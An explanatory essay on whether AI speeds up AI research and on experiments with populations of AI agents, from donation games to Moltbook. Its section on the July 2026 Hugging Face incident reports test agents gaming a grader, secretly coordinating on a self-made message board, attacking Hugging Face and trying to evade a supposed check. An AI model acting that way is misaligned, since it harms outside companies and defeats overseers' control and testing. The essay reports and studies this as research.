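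OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% for launching one and 25% for writing the code for running finished models. If the harder tasks delay the easier ones, Amdahl's law implies that the whole process will speed up much less than the highest of these figures suggests. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) points out that more research activity doesn't by itself show faster scientific progress.

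The first detailed outside measurement of progress at one of these companies is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain this. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and estimates that AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

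The result depends on which models and tests one counts. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with different ways of analysing the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The blogger thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports METR's further reservations that the index may exaggerate the improvement, because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

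Outsiders can't check the finding properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

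The Indian Express reported a much higher estimate from Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model, who said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a trial reported by METR (2025), experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, although they thought the tools were making them faster. Today's tools are much better, but people may still find it hard to judge how much they help. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR (2026) also explained in a progress report that timing people's work has become harder, because many programmers now run agents on several tasks at once.

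The two figures for Anthropic could both be correct. If employees' own work makes up about half of the process and becomes 12 times as fast, while training runs and experiments take as long as before, the whole process becomes 1.9 times as fast. Inflated self-reports would explain the gap equally well. Either way, the measurements are good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, but much weaker evidence that the speed-up will become self-sustaining. Chan and colleagues, writing before METR's report, thought the gains had not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion.

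### One premise, opposite conclusions

People who agree that human progress came mainly from culture have drawn opposite conclusions about AI. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in 2008 on a blog they shared. Hanson argued that people had outgrown other animals largely by sharing innovations, and that progress comes from many small improvements that spread between groups. He therefore expected AI projects to copy and trade ideas, so no single project would outgrow the rest of the world.

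Yudkowsky pointed out that people had improved their tools, sciences and institutions while their brains had hardly changed. An AI system could improve the equivalent of its brain, then use the improved version to make further improvements. On his view, the history of culture shows what minds with a fixed design can achieve, and is a poor guide to what happens when the design can change.

The AI researcher François Chollet took a position closer to Hanson's in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, machines and institutions, and that no individual can do much without them. He also argued that civilisation as a whole already improves itself, yet science advances at a roughly steady pace despite a growing number of scientists.

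That observation is about human scientists, whose numbers grow slowly because they take decades to raise and train. If better AI software quickly produces more AI researchers, diminishing returns might no longer be enough to hold progress steady. Chan and colleagues try to measure this possibility with *r*. Chollet's point about civilisation is stronger, because an AI system also needs instruments, factories and other people's knowledge. But that doesn't mean every mind would use them equally well, since a chimpanzee brought up among people and books doesn't become a scientist.

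Evans and colleagues expect a growing society of people and AI agents. As evidence, they cite their own finding that some reasoning models solve hard problems by simulating a debate between different points of view. These debates became more common when developers rewarded the models only for correct answers. The finding supports the idea that disagreement helps reasoning, but it also gives a reason to doubt their forecast, because a model that can produce a useful debate by itself may not need a society around it.

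Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) go further and reject the idea that AI models are a separate population of minds. They compare the models to writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what others have learned. In their view, AI would change how human culture evolves instead of developing a faster culture of its own. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, build on this view but also treat AI as a new actor in cultural evolution. They acknowledge a mild tension between using models to measure human culture and treating them as participants that change it. The sociologist James Evans co-wrote all three works, so they do not independently support each other.

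The comparison with printing is apt for a model that answers questions from what people have written, but less so for agents that run experiments and write the code for their successors. Even with such agents, people still choose the goals and check the results, as Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* points out. Axios also quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of Evans's co-authors, who thinks democracies, economies and legal systems weren't built to absorb AI at its current rate. AI could therefore advance very quickly inside a few companies while the societies around them change much more slowly.

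Part of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish the number of minds from the number of organisations that control them. The process Chan and colleagues describe would involve millions of AI researchers, so it would be a collective in Evans and colleagues' sense. But one company could control all of them and might then pull ahead of everyone else, as Yudkowsky feared a single system would. Whether it did would depend largely on how fast its discoveries reached its rivals.

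Hanson's forecast depends on new knowledge spreading quickly, but Anthropic's unreleased models and its redactions suggest that companies can keep at least some of their knowledge to themselves. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models are about four months behind the best closed ones. That lead is modest at today's pace, but if progress became ten times as fast, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of today's progress. Rivals could shrink the lead by using AI in their own research, though their models would be weaker.

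## What populations of AI agents have done so far

The argument for faster evolution is mostly about what AI collectives could do, but researchers have also begun to put AI agents in groups and record how they behave. For such groups to evolve as human cultures have, later agents must build on what earlier ones left, and members must keep differing enough to give selection variation to act on. The group should also achieve more than its best member would alone.

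### Cooperation over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether language models could develop a custom of helping strangers who had helped others. In their game, 12 agents each start with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, the agents pair off and one member of each pair decides how much to give the other, who receives twice that amount. No two agents meet twice, so a recipient can never give anything back to the giver. The giver sees only what the recipient gave in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds. Agents finish with 10 units each if nobody gives anything, and with an average of 30,720 if everybody always gives everything.

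Vallinder and Hughes had AI agents play a game over ten generations. After each generation, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. They ran the experiment five times each with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and all agents in a run used the same model. Cooperation rose sharply in three of the five Claude runs and declined slightly in all five GPT-4o runs. In some of the Gemini runs, it rose for a while and then collapsed.

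In the three successful Claude runs, the first generation gave away 50 to 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failed runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect there is a threshold of initial generosity below which agents end up giving little to one another. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but they show that the same model under the same rules can end up with very different customs.

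In another version, agents could give up some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of another agent's. Claude agents did this in 0.06% of encounters and their societies grew somewhat richer, while Gemini agents did it in 14% and theirs grew poorer. The experiment in 16 societies found that human groups also differ in whether punishment helps them cooperate.

The strategies became more elaborate over the generations, though some of the additions were useless. One tenth-generation Claude strategy included a rule for the final 14% of rounds, which the agent could never apply because the agents didn't know how long the game would last. The added complexity is therefore poor evidence that the agents became more skilled. The models are also long out of date, so their ranking is weak evidence about current systems.

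### Notes that outlive their writers

Vallinder and Hughes decided what each new generation would read. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a later simulation from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, the agents largely decided this themselves. The simulation began with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid. All of them used a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They had to find food, could produce offspring, and died after at most 100 time steps. They could also leave written notes, which others could read, edit, carry away or destroy. The model's weights never changed and each agent kept only a short private memory, so the notes were the main lasting store of knowledge.

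The researchers ran eight versions of this world, five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. These are the average results for six of them:

| Version | Steps before the society died out or the run ended | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (scarce food, brief guidance) | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Agents told to be creative | 108 | 9.6 |
| No guidance beyond the rules of the world | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 |
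| Plentiful food, and agents see the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.7 |
| Agents can write notes but not read them | 2,251 | 3.3 |

The agents told to be creative wrote a great deal but hardly foraged or reproduced, so their societies died out after about one lifetime. Seeing more of the past also shortened a society's life. The researchers think the extra text made it harder for agents to decide well. In groups of agents, the researchers found the most aggression and fights over territory where food was plentiful. Those agents also saw more of the past, but this can't explain the result alone, because agents who saw as much of the past but had scarce food showed less of both.

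In the standard version, agents built on earlier notes. In one run, greetings and offers of cooperation led to proposals for sharing energy, then to a formal procedure and a detailed plan that drew on other agents' maps of food. The longest chain of notes in each run averaged 175 links, compared with 102 where food was plentiful. Agents also wrote a "collaboration wiki", orders to report to a command post, and manifestos against such orders.

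This is good evidence that agents reuse what others have left, but cumulative culture also requires know-how that no individual could invent alone. Another language model, which the researchers used as a judge, gave most of the notes a score of zero for novelty. The agents had also learned from human writing what wikis and manifestos look like, so they may have been reproducing familiar forms.

Societies in *TerraLingua* lasted longest when no agent could read the notes. *TerraLingua* suggests that this was because the agents had less to process. Inherited notes did not help these societies survive, whereas inherited knowledge of nardoo kept the Yandruwandha alive where Burke and Wills starved.

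### Strategies that people learned from machines

Discoveries can also pass from machines to people. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) asked 1,155 participants to choose routes through networks of links that added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger gains. People tend to avoid losses, so they rarely discovered this strategy. A learning program found it after practising on 1,000 networks, while human participants had time to practise on only six.

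The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half were entirely human, and the other half had three machines in the first generation. Participants in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a machine.

Only one of the 600 people in the human populations discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people were still using it in the last generation, three generations after the last people who had learned directly from a machine. The other six mixed populations learned it and then lost it. The mixed populations' average advantage over the human ones shrank from 405 points in the first generation after the machines to 229 in the last.

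The experimenters chose a strategy that was hard to find but fairly easy to learn, and they showed participants who was doing well. In their simulation, machines didn't help populations keep a hard-to-find strategy when learners copied someone at random. This fits Henrich's model, where progress depends on copying the best performers.

Many machine discoveries may be much harder for people to learn. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast Go players, who have improved by studying AlphaGo's moves, with users of AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold's predictions are very useful, but people haven't gained new intuitions from them. If most discoveries by AI collectives were like this, people would have to keep relying on the machines.

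### When teams of agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of agents with single agents that had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. It tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and task, using six sets of tasks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The largest gain was in financial analysis, where agents can research different parts of a question separately. Teams with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent, which would raise a success rate of 30% to 54%. On planning tasks in a game, where each step depends on the ones before, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent. On web searches, the best team structure did only 9% better.

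A single agent has its whole history available at every step. Members of a team have to summarise what they know for each other, which loses information and uses part of the budget. Errors multiplied about 17-fold in teams whose members worked separately and then pooled their results, compared with about fourfold when a coordinator checked the work first. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time.

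Kim and colleagues compared teams with a single agent that had the whole team's budget. This is a harder test than the strict definition of collective intelligence requires, because a team could fail it and still do better than any member working with only its own share. But it is the right comparison for a company deciding how to use a fixed number of computers. The statistical model they fitted to their results is more useful for choosing how to organise agents than for predicting how well they will do, since it picked the best structure in 87% of new cases but explained only 37% of the variation in scores.

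### Two million agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network on which more than two million AI agents write posts and comment on each other's. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, used it to find out whether collective intelligence appears without anyone organising it. They wrote the strict definition as a formula:

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is what agent *i* produces alone on task *x*, and *g* is what the group produces when its members interact in manner *I*. If the agents never read each other's posts, the group is just a collection of separate individuals, however many there are.

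The researchers posted three kinds of problem from their own accounts, which looked like those of ordinary agents. The first kind came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The second kind consisted of school mathematics problems with the necessary facts scattered over several comments. The third kind only required agents to continue a count by writing the next number.

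| Problem | Posts | Posts without an outside reply | Results where agents replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | 3 of 35 discussions reached the right answer |
| Mathematics with scattered facts | 103 | 90% | 11 of 12 attempts were right |
| Counting | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 replies continued the count correctly |

Li and colleagues gave the exam questions to two of the models that agents on Moltbook commonly use, as a stand-in for the best member. GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%, while Moltbook's discussions reached the right answer to 0.14%. On the 35 questions that drew comments, GPT-5.2 got five right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got seven, compared with three for the discussions.

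Discussions could still contain useful hints, so Li and colleagues removed comments that gave an answer and showed the rest to nine models. Three models then did better, five did worse and one did the same. These changes are too small to mean much, since none was larger than four questions out of 35. Without any comments, GPT-5.2 got five of the 35 right in one part of the study and three in another, a difference as large as its improvement after reading the comments.

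The mathematics problems are more informative. Agents could combine facts from several comments when they tried, but they rarely tried. Li and colleagues rightly conclude that large numbers don't produce collective intelligence by themselves. But the agents had no particular reason to answer strangers' exam questions, and people on a social network would probably ignore most such questions too. Ordinary posts did not lead to much conversation either. The most popular ones attracted nearly ten different commenters on average, but discussion seldom went beyond one round of replies.

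### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a much smaller group of agents that shared a problem cooperated far more. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from each other. By mistake, some of them had impossible tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents looking for a way to cheat noticed traces of others in a shared system, and one set up a message board there.

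Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the automated grader for their tasks worked.

The agents organised themselves quickly, and more than 50 had joined the board within a few hours. The agent that started the board later passed its findings to a newcomer with the same task, and this newcomer became the main coordinator. While active, the coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. The agents also developed signals for claiming a task, vetoing an action or telling others to stop. Some risked ruining their own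 results by running experiments to get information for the others.

METR judges that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone. If so, the group met the strict standard for collective intelligence, at least for some of its projects. But the investigation took place after the event and had no comparison group of isolated agents. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Even so, the volume of messages leaves little doubt that agents can share information and divide work without anyone designing a way for them to do so.

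The group also made a serious mistake. Within hours, its members had worked out how to produce answers that the grader would have accepted. They thought the grader would also check how they had obtained the answers, though as far as METR knows, OpenAI had not set up any such check. Fast communication on the board spread this belief along with the group's discoveries, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round the supposed check. None of them managed to establish that the belief was wrong.

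New batches of agents joined on 10 and 11 July and learned from what earlier agents had written on the board. Activity then fell sharply as many agents' runs ended. Chan and colleagues worry that more capable systems could form lasting networks outside the computers of the company that runs them.

### Whether agents stay different

A group that agrees quickly can coordinate well, but it may lose the variety that selection needs. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues had agents repeatedly meet in pairs and choose a name from a list, earning points if their choices matched. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters, yet whole populations settled on a single name without a leader.

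The choice of name was often predictable. When the options were Q and M, the population settled on M in all 40 runs. When they were X and Y, it settled on X in all 40. With F and J, it settled on F in only 24 of 40, which is weak evidence of a preference, since a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. When agents could choose any letter, they favoured A from the start, and their populations settled on it.

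Keeping groups partly separate to protect variety helped people in Derex and Boyd's experiment, but it preserves no alternatives if 40 separate groups of agents all arrive at M. Selection between the groups then has nothing to act on.

No name has an advantage over another in this game, so the result doesn't show how varied agents are when they write or solve problems. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examined open-ended requests from real users and reported that a model tends to give similar answers when asked the same thing repeatedly, and that different models also give similar answers to one another. In its best-known example, many models wrote metaphors about time, and the answers appeared to fall into only two clusters.

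Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that the metaphors did not fall into two clusters. They also objected that the earlier study had compared answers to one request with answers to unrelated requests. Two metaphors about time will have more in common than a metaphor and a recipe, even if the writers are very original. Some similarity remained under a more demanding comparison, but much of the similarity first reported had come from answering the same request.

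The earlier study also concluded that developers would need to change how they train models, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the instructions reliably made answers more varied. They don't claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real. Their finding about instructions is encouraging for AI collectives, but more varied wording doesn't guarantee that agents will make different mistakes.

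### Training on model output

Variety can also disappear between generations of models. If developers train each model only on text from the previous one, rare material is lost first. Suppose an idea appears in 1% of the texts a model writes, and the next model is trained on 100 of those texts chosen at random. The chance that none of them contains the idea is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Later models then can't recover the idea from their predecessors. Real training sets are vastly larger, but there are also vastly more rare ideas that could be lost.

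Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that models got worse when each generation was trained on the previous generation's output, an effect they called model collapse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers don't usually throw away the older data. In their experiments, models did not collapse when each generation's output was added to the original human data instead of replacing it.

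They also proved a version of this for linear regression, a simple method of fitting a line to data. If each generation replaces the data, the error caused by noise grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten it is ten times as large as at first. If the data accumulate, the second generation adds only a quarter as much error as the first, the third a ninth, and so on. The total is at most:

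1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

So the error never exceeds 1.64 times its original size, however many generations follow. Language models are much more complicated than fitted lines, and a limit on average error doesn't ensure that every rare idea survives. But the two results are compatible, and together they suggest that AI collectives should keep a record of what people and earlier systems produced, instead of learning only from the latest output. (Rylan Schaeffer helped write both this reply and the critique of the hivemind study, so the two are not fully independent.)

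### What short experiments leave out

Most of these studies cover a few days or a few generations. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists how short experiments relate to long-term evolution as an open question for mixed populations of people and AI.

Short runs can miss rare events. If a society has a 1% chance of collapsing in each generation, five runs of ten generations have a 61% chance of showing no collapse, but fewer than one society in a hundred would last 500 generations.

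Weak selection is also hard to detect. If a strategy spreads with an advantage of 3% per generation, ten generations raise its share from 10% to only 13%. In a population of 12, that increase is less than half an agent, and chance would easily hide it. Over a few hundred generations in a large population, the same advantage would let the strategy take over.

Researchers also fixed the rules. They decided that the richest half would survive in the donation game and how food appeared in *TerraLingua*. Outside the laboratory, developers and customers decide which agents to keep, and they may change their minds because of what the agents do. Han and colleagues add that laws change too, and that agents from one company may act together, while most models of mixed populations treat agents as independent.

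The agents in both simulations also used a single, unchanging model throughout each run. Developers now replace their models every few months, and the differences between Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o suggest that a custom that suits one model may not last once another replaces it. None of the language-model agents in these experiments could improve its own weights or design, so the experiments don't test the possibility behind the fastest forecasts, that what a collective learns could make its members better at learning.
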